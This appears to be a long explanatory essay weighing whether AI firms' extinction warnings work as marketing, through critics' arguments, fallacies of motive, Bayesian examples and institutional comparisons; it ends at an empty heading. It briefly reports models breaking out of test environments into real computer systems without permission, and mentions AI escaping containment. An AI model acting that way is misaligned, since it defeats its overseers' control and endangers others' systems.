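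Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

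People were already nervous. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission (Kaitlyn Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Associated Press, 2026). By 10 September, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026).

Investors had reasons to pay attention too. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Anthropic hoped to do so as early as mid-October, according to Fortune (2026). On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. News like that can impress investors without any mention of extinction.

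Coxon had expected the suspicion, and wrote in his post that it was "not a marketing stunt". According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did still own shares in OpenAI, which might rise if his warning made all AI look more powerful, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems an unlikely way to raise their value.

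Parts of his thread could nonetheless pass for advertising. He told readers not to underestimate systems that would soon "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Anyone who believed that might well want to invest in the company, so the first three steps of the sales argument fit the episode quite well.

The fourth step fits badly. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly, and the man in charge of the problem at Anthropic said the company had no plan, which does little to advertise it as able to control a monster. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes his letter to the prime minister and the heads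 of the UN and the OECD, which noted that some people put the warnings down to "marketing hype" before a share sale. He thought governments had to step in either way.

The critics who did call it marketing had different complaints. Marx thought the warnings sounded like the plot of a science fiction film and doubted that the industry could be trusted to say where its technology was heading. Seymour began with Vinsel's definition of criti-hype and said that this case fit it exactly. He did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said, but he described Hubinger's statement as "officially sanctioned". Stanciuc found it remarkable that someone in Hubinger's position would say such a thing, and described the statement as unprompted. This disagreement matters because Anthropic's motives are much more relevant if it approved the statement than if it merely tolerated an employee's post.

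(Seymour also argues that a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does.)

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complained that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone and no evidence that it would. He blamed journalists for repeating round numbers without asking where they came from, and said that most companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage. He called the warnings "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" and compared them to earlier failed predictions by technology executives. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years.

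Those failed promises are good reasons to distrust executives, but a record of excessive optimism is an odd basis for thinking that the same people exaggerate danger. The fable in Jones's title raises another problem for his argument. The villagers stop believing the boy who cries wolf too often, and Jones says this is now happening with the public, which no longer knows what to believe. If so, the advertisement is failing, at least with the public. He might reply that investors are a separate audience and still believe it. Jones also accepts that a rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure, and he complains that wild predictions make such risks harder to take seriously.

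Writers on the left disagreed about this. Two days before Seymour's essay appeared, David Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

### Strategy, sincere belief or side effect

Writers who agree that frightening talk sells AI disagree about how much anyone intends it to. The term "criti-hype" covers three different claims here, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

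Some critics say AI companies frighten people on purpose because it is good for business. Weiss-Blatt says this of Altman, and Jones says it of the industry in general. Marx writes in a title that "Big AI" wants people to believe in the danger so that it can make money. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction scenario a story that the industry has imposed. Bode thinks executives do this, and that they also hope to scare lawmakers into passing rules that suit them.

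To establish this, a critic would need evidence of intent, such as an internal memo or testimony from someone who helped plan the campaign. Weiss-Blatt mainly offers Altman's public remarks, which show that he often says frightening things but not why. One of them counts against her. In 2016 Altman said that he worried about an attack by AI, among other disasters, and that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and a patch of land in Big Sur he could fly to. OpenAI was then a few months old and had nothing to sell, so the remark does not look like part of a marketing plan, though it may show poor judgement.

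Newport's June article comes close to this view without adopting it. If the companies really think their products may cause catastrophe, he argues, they must stop building them at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. Either way, he argues, they are behaving monstrously. But someone can believe that the danger is real, that a rival will build the technology anyway, and that it is better to build it first. Coxon says many of his former colleagues believe this. A person who accepts this argument is not pretending to be afraid, though the argument may be a bad one and is certainly convenient for people who enjoy the work.

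**Some critics accept that the warnings may be sincere but think they help sell AI anyway.** Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are acting in good faith. Bode takes a similar view of engineers, who he thinks have read too much science fiction and got "spooked by their own algorithmic card tricks". An early example, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023), observes that Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, both got useful publicity from warning about AI, but allows that they might believe their warnings. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus told people not to worry about extinction by 2030, but he also defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought him well placed to report what his colleagues believed.

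In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which Johnson quotes, Bender and Hanna say that some signatories of public statements on AI risk are genuinely concerned, while others, such as Musk and Altman, are running a con to attract investment. Their slogan, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", fits someone who signs a warning and then founds an AI company better than it fits Senator Sanders, who wants to halt the industry's main project. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to Sanders after he hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI.

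The science writer Adam Becker makes a similar division in an *Atlantic* article that Johnson also discusses. He thinks most technology experts who invoke films like *The Terminator* are grifters, but that the sincere ones help the industry too. His example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Becker says it shares the executives' fantasy that one technology will settle everything, and that those who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who predict salvation. Both sides do expect superintelligence, but that doesn't mean they serve the same interests, since someone who persuades a government to ban a product has not helped the firm that makes it.

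After Coxon's resignation, Newport no longer thought money was the main reason the companies were building dangerous systems. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guessed that the reason was an ideology of technological salvation, a phrase he took from Becker, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He was concerned about AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. He thought the companies could stop developing these with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue".

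In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a shorter follow-up, Newport still says that OpenAI may have wanted a good score on a hacking test before its share sale. But the more he talked to people connected with the companies, the more he came to think that they meant what they said. His shift is some evidence that they were sincere, since he had reason to prefer the cynical explanation he had just published in the *New York Times*.

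In one version of the charge, monster imagery advertises AI whether or not the people using it believe it. Serazio writes that the "doomsday handwringing" of people like Coxon is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that a warning can be both true and an advertisement. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years, I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, says that apocalyptic ideas add to the hype and serve the industry's need for capital. Chess comes closest to this view. She complains of fictions "stolen from mythology and science fiction, and repackaged into investor annual reports", but she is more interested in who gains power over whom when people talk about machines as spirits than in whether the storytellers are lying.

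Facts about the speaker do the least to weaken this version of the charge. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he was not running a sales campaign, but Serazio never said he was, so they don't affect Serazio's argument. This version depends entirely on how audiences respond to the image, and testing it would require finding out whether investors and customers who hear that AI may kill them value it more.

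The charge also applies to the critics. If pictures of killer machines sell AI no matter who shows them or why, then Jacobin was selling AI when it put Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator at the top of Seymour's essay, and Newport was selling it with a headline about killing billions of people. A critic could answer that the accompanying argument cancels the picture's effect. Perhaps it does, but then the effect depends on what people say about the monster, and Coxon's readers also saw his argument that the companies were irresponsible.

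### Wanting the monster

Advertising usually has to make people want something, and the medievalist Jeffrey Jerome Cohen offered a theory in 1996 of why they might want a monster. The sixth of his seven theses is that fear of the monster is a kind of desire. Monsters do what is forbidden, so people who would never do such things can enjoy imagining them, especially from the safety of a cinema seat. *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) applies Cohen's theses to AI. Tlili notes that "monster" comes from Latin words for showing and warning, and finds the same mixture of fear and desire in attitudes to AI. People fear AI because it may take their jobs, and want it because it may improve their schools and hospitals.

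That is a looser idea than Cohen's. Someone who hopes AI will improve hospitals and fears it will cause unemployment has separate attitudes to two different effects, and could have the fear without the hope. Cohen meant that the frightening thing attracts people *because* it is frightening. The sales argument depends on his stronger claim, or something like it, and Tlili's examples don't support that claim. Tlili also retitles the sixth thesis as a fear of the self, and writes mostly about people's worries over their own skills and prejudices.

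Johnson's examples are closer to Cohen's idea. He recalls François Truffaut's remark that anti-war films end up glorifying war, because the horrors of war look noble and necessary on screen. He also compares AI doomsaying to predictions of the end times, which some believers find reassuring because they believe they are on the side of the power that will do the destroying. Both comparisons suggest how a warning might attract the people it was meant to repel, but they don't show how often that happens.

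His example of the prophet Jonah is weaker. He cites it to show that predicting people's destruction only makes them more devoted. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They believe him and give up their evil ways, and God spares them. Their devotion is to the God who sent the warning, and they stop doing what put them in danger. Soares would presumably welcome the same reaction from AI companies.

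Johnson's strongest example is Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, who credited Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" as an inspiration. In the story, from the early 1960s, the world's telephones link up to form a mind that crashes planes, launches missiles and wipes out humanity. Seymour gives a similar account of OpenAI, in which the founders feared what AI might do and started a company to make it. In both cases the frightening idea appealed to people who thought they could build the thing themselves, but this does not show that it appeals to customers.

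## The reply that a speaker's motive does not show whether a warning is true

Even if the critics are right that frightening talk sells AI, and that AI executives know it, the machines could still be as dangerous as the executives say. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this reply in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

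They share much of the critics' cynicism. They call some AI executives two-faced and give Sam Altman as an example. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They say that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he left this out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity.

In their view, knowing whether executives can raise money by talking about danger helps people a little in judging how far to trust the executives, but hardly at all in predicting how a machine smarter than people would behave. The danger would be the same if the talk lost money. To learn about the danger, people have to ask about the technology, for example whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

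The reply refutes anyone who argues that the warnings are false because companies profit from them. Few of the critics argue exactly that, and some, like Serazio, accept that the danger may be real. A headline about marketing leaves the impression that the reader can stop worrying, and the reply works better against that impression.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask people to stop arguing about the people around the technology, but they don't entirely follow this advice, because they also list worried people who have no corporate incentives. The list includes respected academics, the late Pope, members of Congress and Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and in 2023 put the chance that AI will kill everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent". That is a fair answer to someone who thinks only people selling AI are worried. But the Pope had no special knowledge of machine learning and probably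 got his concern from researchers, so treating it as separate evidence would count the researchers twice.

### Krueger's testimony

On 2 February 2026, a Canadian parliamentary committee on privacy and ethics heard from three people who want to stop the race to superintelligence. Luc Thériault, a member for the Bloc Québécois, asked what to make of companies that warn about their own products but keep developing them. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute blamed competition. He told the committee that two heads of AI companies had just said at Davos that they would like to slow down but felt they could not do it alone.

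David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, said that people were using the idea of extinction to push a story about a "corporate PR stunt". He called the story "demonstrably false" because the concerns are decades old and predate OpenAI and Anthropic. He accepted that the heads of the companies might sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, but he thought they were mainly desperate for someone to step in. He also said that some carry on because they want to make a great deal of money, and some because they would like to see AI replace humanity.

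The age of the concern shows that these companies did not invent it. It doesn't show that they aren't using it now, as Krueger partly concedes, or that the concern is correct, since people can be wrong about something for decades. "Demonstrably false" is therefore too strong for any version of the advertising charge except the crudest, that the companies invented the concern.

Krueger doesn't sell a chatbot, but he isn't a neutral witness either. He told the committee that he had worried about extinction since 2012 and had initiated the 2023 statement that put the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also said he had entered the field hoping the experts had good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about the danger. If that is true, he did not start out wanting to believe in it.

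### The genetic fallacy and the interested witness

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin rather than the evidence for it. Logicians often discuss it alongside the *ad hominem* argument, in which someone cites something bad about a speaker as a reason to reject what the speaker says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* distinguishes three forms of *ad hominem*, and all three have appeared in the debate about AI.

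The abusive form attacks the speaker's character or standing. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marcus found some people calling Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence, and others calling him an entry-level employee, which Marcus thought absurd. Even if true, neither description would be evidence about AI.

In a circumstantial ad hominem, a critic attributes a view to self-interest rather than evidence. The encyclopedia's example is a factory owner whose studies find that the factory's pollution is within the law. People may reject the studies as self-serving, but they could still be sound.

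The third form, *tu quoque* ("you too"), rejects advice because the adviser does not follow it. Newport comes close to this when he says that companies which believed their own warnings would stop work at once. Their failure to stop may show that they are hypocrites or that they doubt what they say, but it doesn't show that the work is safe. One of Newport's commenters pointed out that fossil fuel companies went on selling fuel even though they knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks.

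Still, the origins of a belief seem to matter sometimes. Yudkowsky's own essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, on the site Read the Sequences, makes this point with the chess computer Deep Blue. People who cannot check a move it recommends still trust the move, and they are right to judge it by its source, because they know how the program searches for good moves.

Kevin Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) explains when a belief's origin is evidence about whether it is true. A belief that comes from a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, is probably true. If the process is unreliable, such as wishful thinking or asking a magic eight-ball, the origin isn't evidence either way. An eight-ball, for instance, gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the process is what Klement calls "anti-reliable",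 meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Such processes are rare. One of Klement's examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe.

The same caution applies to praise. Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows she will lose the election otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her campaign money, voters might admire her courage, but that would not make it right. Coxon's lost shares are evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he is correct about superintelligence. Marcus thought some of what Coxon said was speculative and some was outside his expertise.

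Klement also describes a case where it is logical to bring up motives. Suppose someone argues that AI must be dangerous because so many of the people building it are frightened. This assumes that seeing real danger best explains their fear. A critic can offer another explanation, such as money or the influence of anxious colleagues. If that explanation is at least as good, the argument from their fear fails. The danger may still be real, but anyone who believes in it needs a different argument.

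Courts treat interested witnesses in much the same way. A juror who learns that a witness will inherit the dead man's house may stop relying on her testimony, but should not conclude that everything she said is false.

### An example with numbers

A company's warning should be discounted more the more often the company would give it if the claim were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford measure the strength of an argument with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. On their account, arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on the probabilities involved.

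Suppose a company says that its new model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. Before hearing this, an outsider thought there was a 20% chance that a model of this kind could do it. Bayes' theorem gives the chance after the warning:

chance the claim is true = (20% × warning rate if true) ÷ (20% × warning rate if true + 80% × warning rate if false)

In an example with 100 imaginary models, 20 have the capability and 80 do not. The table shows what the outsider should believe after different kinds of evidence.

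| Evidence | How often it appears if the claim is true | How often it appears if the claim is false | Models with the capability | Models without it | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from a company that warns equally often either way | 90% | 90% | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Warning from a company that warns more often when the claim is true | 90% | 60% | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Warning from a company that warns more often when the claim is false | 30% | 60% | 6 | 48 | 11% |
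| Pass in an independent test | 90% | 5% | 18 | 4 | 82% |

In the first row, the company warns about nearly everything, so its warning is worthless as evidence and the chance stays at 20%. It does not fall to zero, because the outsider's original reasons for saying 20% did not depend on the company.

The second company has a strong motive to exaggerate and issues false warnings for 60% of the models that lack the capability. Even so, its warning slightly raises the chance that the claim is true, because the company warns even more often when a model has the capability.

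An honest company might also warn 90% of the time when the claim is true but raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when it is false. Its warning would lift the chance that the claim is true from 20% to about 69%. If a profit motive raises its false alarm rate to 60%, the same warning lifts the chance only to about 27%. A sensible listener who discounts the interested company's warning is making this kind of adjustment, and it can be large. But if the company still warns 90% of the time when the claim is true, its warning cannot lower the chance below 20% unless its false alarm rate also passes 90%.

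The chance falls only in the third row, where the company warns twice as often when the claim is false as when it is true. This is Klement's anti-reliable source. A sceptic who wants to treat a warning as evidence against a capability therefore has to show that companies warn more often when their products are weak than when they are strong. It is not enough to show that the company profits from warnings, or even that most of its warnings are false. In the second row, 48 of the 66 warnings are false, but a warning is still weak evidence that the claim is true.

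Companies with weak models might issue more warnings, because they may need to hint at powers they cannot demonstrate to customers. Serazio comes closest to claiming this when he writes that the sales pitch has become more frenzied as the economics of AI have become more precarious. But a very capable model can still lose money, so shaky finances are not a sign of a weak product. The models also improved greatly over the same years, which could equally explain why the warnings grew louder.

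A proper comparison would check warnings from many companies, and the times they stayed silent, against later test results. Without one, the obvious cases don't support the sceptic. OpenAI and Anthropic are well known for their warnings and are among the leaders in the technology. Meta, where senior people played down the danger, was not ahead of them. But these are only three companies, and other differences between them may explain the pattern.

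An independent test is much stronger evidence than any of these warnings, because a model without the capability would rarely pass. It can also persuade people who disagree about the company. Someone who thought the capability was 11% likely to be real after the warning should move to about 69% after the model passes the test, and someone who was at 27% should move to about 87%, so both should think the capability is probably real. This assumes that the test is independent. If the company designed it to produce an impressive result, models without the capability would pass more often, and passing would be weaker evidence.

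All these figures are invented, but each change would go in the same direction from any starting point other than zero or 100%. The example is also about a capability that someone can test. No comparable test exists for the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, so people who doubt it have no such result to change their minds.

### When a company says its product is safe

Companies have traditionally played down the dangers of their products. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that they decided to say more research was needed rather than fight the findings directly. Other industries copied them. He notes that even the nuclear industry, which has real catastrophes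 to worry about, always minimised the risk.

The same arithmetic applies to a company's reassurances. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous, and the company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such products, the company would call 92 safe, and 16 of those would be dangerous. Its reassurance therefore lowers the chance of danger only slightly, from 20% to about 17%.

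The cigarette companies' motives were a good reason not to rely on what they said about smoking, but it took medical research to show that smoking causes cancer.

Anyone who discounts a warning from an Anthropic employee because he owns shares should also discount claims by people with money in AI that there is nothing to fear. Marc Andreessen, who has ridiculed fears of extinction, is a technology investor. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he expressed scepticism about speculative predictions about AI. Both had an interest in avoiding strict regulation, but both may still have been right. Anyone who discounts their views because of that interest should also discount Altman's testimony to Congress, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that he left out what he most feared.

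### Who has to prove what

Critics can reply that the burden of proof lies with the person who announces a capability. When Jones asked how AI would wipe out humanity, the answer he found was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. He says there is no evidence of this. That is an overstatement, since AI systems already do part of the work of developing their successors, but this is still far from a machine that improves itself beyond anyone's control.

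The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a theory of argument in which people who state a view must defend it when asked, and evading this burden of proof is a fallacy. Under that rule, someone who warns that AI is dangerous can't defend the warning by telling critics to prove that it isn't.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opposing arguments about AI risk into their premises, attributes a stronger version to Andreessen. He holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that claims about AI destroying humanity are unfalsifiable, so no observation could count against them. He also finds these claims contradictory because the imagined machine is capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail it.

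The first of these points follows from Bayes' theorem. If the outsider had started at 1% instead of 20%, a pass in the same test would have raised the chance to only about 15%. A second, equally good and independent test would then raise it to about 77%. A surprising claim does need more evidence, and how much more depends on how surprising one first judges it to be.

*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, an essay posted on LessWrong, denies that the claim is surprising. Its author thinks that optimists picture a few scenarios, perhaps from *The Terminator*, and find them improbable, when the real claim is only that AI could be harmful. That claim is ordinary, but Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans, and evidence that AI can do harm doesn't come close to establishing that estimate.

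Andreessen's other points are weaker. Researchers can test many of the steps that might lead to human extinction, such as whether a model can break into a computer system, even though no one would survive to observe extinction itself. A machine can also be capable and still pursue a badly chosen goal, as Norbert Wiener's war-game machine does.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument about the burden of proof. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, people would ask for their evidence. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone who forecasts a horse race. This is particularly so when the restriction burdens some more than others,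 as it would if the government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly.

Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of human extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there have been no past extinctions by AI. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and people with strong records in forecasting spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI researchers overestimate the danger, because many joined the field believing that AI can change the world and then hear the same belief from everyone around them. This is a claim about where the estimates come from, but it is legitimate because the estimates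 rest on the forecasters' judgement.

Their objection applies fully to Hubinger's 10 percent estimate, but a claim that the risk is close to zero would also be a guess. The objection also leaves open who should bear the burden of proof. Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, told the Canadian committee that AI companies should be treated like drug companies, which must show that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. On that view, the builders of superintelligence are making the extraordinary claim that they can control it. Krueger added that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, so a strict version of Tegmark's rule would stop the work.

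### Scarce attention

Some critics care less about whether the warnings are true than about what they distract from. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this "Distraction Argument". The argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns the attention of companies and legislators to the future, and that it therefore distracts people from the harms AI does now.

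They were not convinced. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings had caused this. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had attracted the money, and that the rush of money had then made people more worried. Even if warnings did bring in investment, some of it could pay for work on present harms. (Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. That is a reason to check the argument, which a reader can do without trusting him.)

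Kayser-Bril thinks the distraction has already happened. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules companies had drawn up in the United States. He says that a few months later she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his theory but doesn't prove it, since ordinary lobbying over costs could have had the same result. And the EU did adopt the Act in 2024, including rules on discrimination and deepfakes, two of the harms he says the warnings pushed aside.

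The general point about attention holds despite these doubts. A legislature has limited time, and a true warning can use up hours that would have done more good elsewhere. But how much time a danger deserves depends partly on how likely it is, so critics who make this argument still need some view of whether the warnings are true.

### Critics who dispute the capabilities

Many critics do have such a view, and the reply from Yudkowsky and Soares does not answer them. At a briefing in September 2026, reported in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), two Spanish AI researchers criticised the warnings on different grounds. Ramón López de Mántaras said that describing models in human terms makes them look autonomous and very powerful to investors and customers, and so becomes "a marketing ploy". Senén Barro said there was currently no basis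 for claiming that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk, though AI had become capable and autonomous enough to raise clear concerns about cybersecurity. Barro's objection does not depend on whether companies profit from fear.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) responds to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares in the way they ask people to. He divides their argument into three steps (an intelligence explosion, the superintelligence that would result, and a lethal mismatch between its goals and human interests) and examines each one, so someone who thinks he is wrong has to defend those steps.

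In his June article, Newport complains about motives but also assures readers, "as a computer scientist", that companies can build very useful products on generative AI without moving towards any existential harm. This claim bears on whether the warnings are true, but he supports it mainly by citing his profession, and Krueger, also a computer scientist, told the Canadian committee nearly the opposite.

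## Critics who reject both the monster and its dismissal

Some critics say an AI system can do great harm without a will of its own, and sometimes without working well. They reject the assumption, made by most people who argue about AI hype, that the danger depends on how powerful the machines are.

### The shoggoth's older relatives

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepted the monster image but denied that the monster was new. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), an essay for *The Economist*, they agreed that language models are shoggoths but said that markets and bureaucracies are their much older cousins. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi called the models "still-minor members" of the family.

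Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, explains how these systems are alike. Each takes in more knowledge than any one person could hold and condenses it into something people can use. A company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how miners extract lithium, only what lithium costs. A state sorts its citizens into categories so that officials can tax and govern people they will never meet. Opinion polls turn millions of vague and changeable views into a figure for what "the public" wants. A language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing in a similar way.

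Every such summary leaves something out, and the omission can hurt people. In *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the whole lot at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the grading looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble describing what AI does to them.

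Farrell accepts three of the five things that calling AI a monster can mean: that it has great power, that it is indifferent, and that nobody understands its nature. He rejects the idea that it has a will of its own. He thinks the thing behind the mask is incomprehensible because it condenses so much of what people have written, and that neither a market nor a language model can make choices on its own behalf.

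Farrell writes that machine learning will not rise up and overturn us "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "or any less" implies that machine learning could be as disruptive as those systems have been. Even statistics, which have no goals, can contribute to a disaster. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops accordingly, and more than 30 million people starved.

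Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, also thinks that AI can be dangerous without being malignant. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he complains that science fiction scenarios mainly express fear and don't help anyone find realistic policies. But he finds it plausible that an AI could hack its way out of the system meant to hold it, and says this is already happening.

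Farrell and Shalizi are more interested in how AI interacts with the older systems. If senior Chinese officials use language models to assess their subordinates, for example, the subordinates will learn to write documents that the models rate highly. Belief in superhuman AI can also affect institutions before any such machine exists. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of the two asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of those jobs anyway. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed person, but it illustrates the harm that exaggeration could do.

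Comparing AI to markets and states makes it seem less new, though not necessarily less impressive. Markets and states are among the most powerful things people have made, so the comparison might still appeal to investors. It can also become too broad to be useful. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, extends it to the Protestant ethic and the Manhattan Project, and readers can learn little about language models in particular from a category that includes both.

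The comparison with markets and states is also a poor guide to what later systems might do. Shalizi himself points out that markets and states "actually run on human beings". Clerks can refuse to carry out an order, and a bureaucracy stops if enough of them do. An AI agent that works for days unsupervised needs no clerks, so people lack one of the checks they have on markets and states. And even if models summarise knowledge as markets do, it doesn't follow that they will lack goals as markets do.

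Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future, but they do predict that no plausible successor to today's AI will replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise. One of their reasons holds however good AI becomes. American officials who ran work relief in the 1930s had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and they could not calculate how to weigh these goals. A more capable machine making that decision would still be making a political choice. Their other reason is that statistical models do well on average by sacrificing accuracy on rare or new cases. That reason has held up less well, at least in mathematics.

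Some critics would rather drop the monster image than redirect it. After Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence", Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argued that good regulation requires dismantling such mythological language. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that even people who protest against "AI" reinforce the companies' hype if they treat it as a single agent, because the word doesn't refer to any one thing. This objection applies only partly to Farrell and Shalizi, because they ask which institution is using which system and who loses by it.

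### The imperial octopus

The historian Antoinette Burton also thinks the shoggoth is really about power, but she starts from its appearance. In *The Octopus Is Back* (2024), she observes that the creature in the meme looks much like an octopus, which has symbolized world domination for at least 150 years. She describes cartoons from the 1880s in which the octopus has the head of John Bull, who stands for England, and each limb is labeled with the name of a possession, such as India, Egypt, Jamaica or Malta.

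Burton calls empires "the original racial bias machines" and worries that a cute octopus will amuse people instead of exposing exploitation. As one example of harm, she cites a 2023 study of AI in radiology in which algorithms referred fewer Black patients for further care than white patients with similar signs of disease.

She also says that the Victorian satirist Fred W. Rose used the octopus in his maps to show British military ambition. But Rose's best-known map, from 1877, shows Russia, Britain's rival, as the octopus. Her general point largely holds, because Rose was still using the octopus to accuse a country of greed for territory.

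Burton doesn't show that anyone who drew or shared the shoggoth was thinking of these cartoons, and she complains that people in technology know too little about empire to make the connection. The history of an image also can't show that AI is biased, which takes evidence like the radiology study. But her comparison does show that the meme leaves out who is responsible. The cartoon octopus has John Bull's head, so readers know whom to blame, whereas the shoggoth wears a smiley mask and the picture doesn't include the company that made it. Her version also avoids overstating AI, since software can treat patients unequally without being especially powerful.

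### What AI is useful for, and to whom

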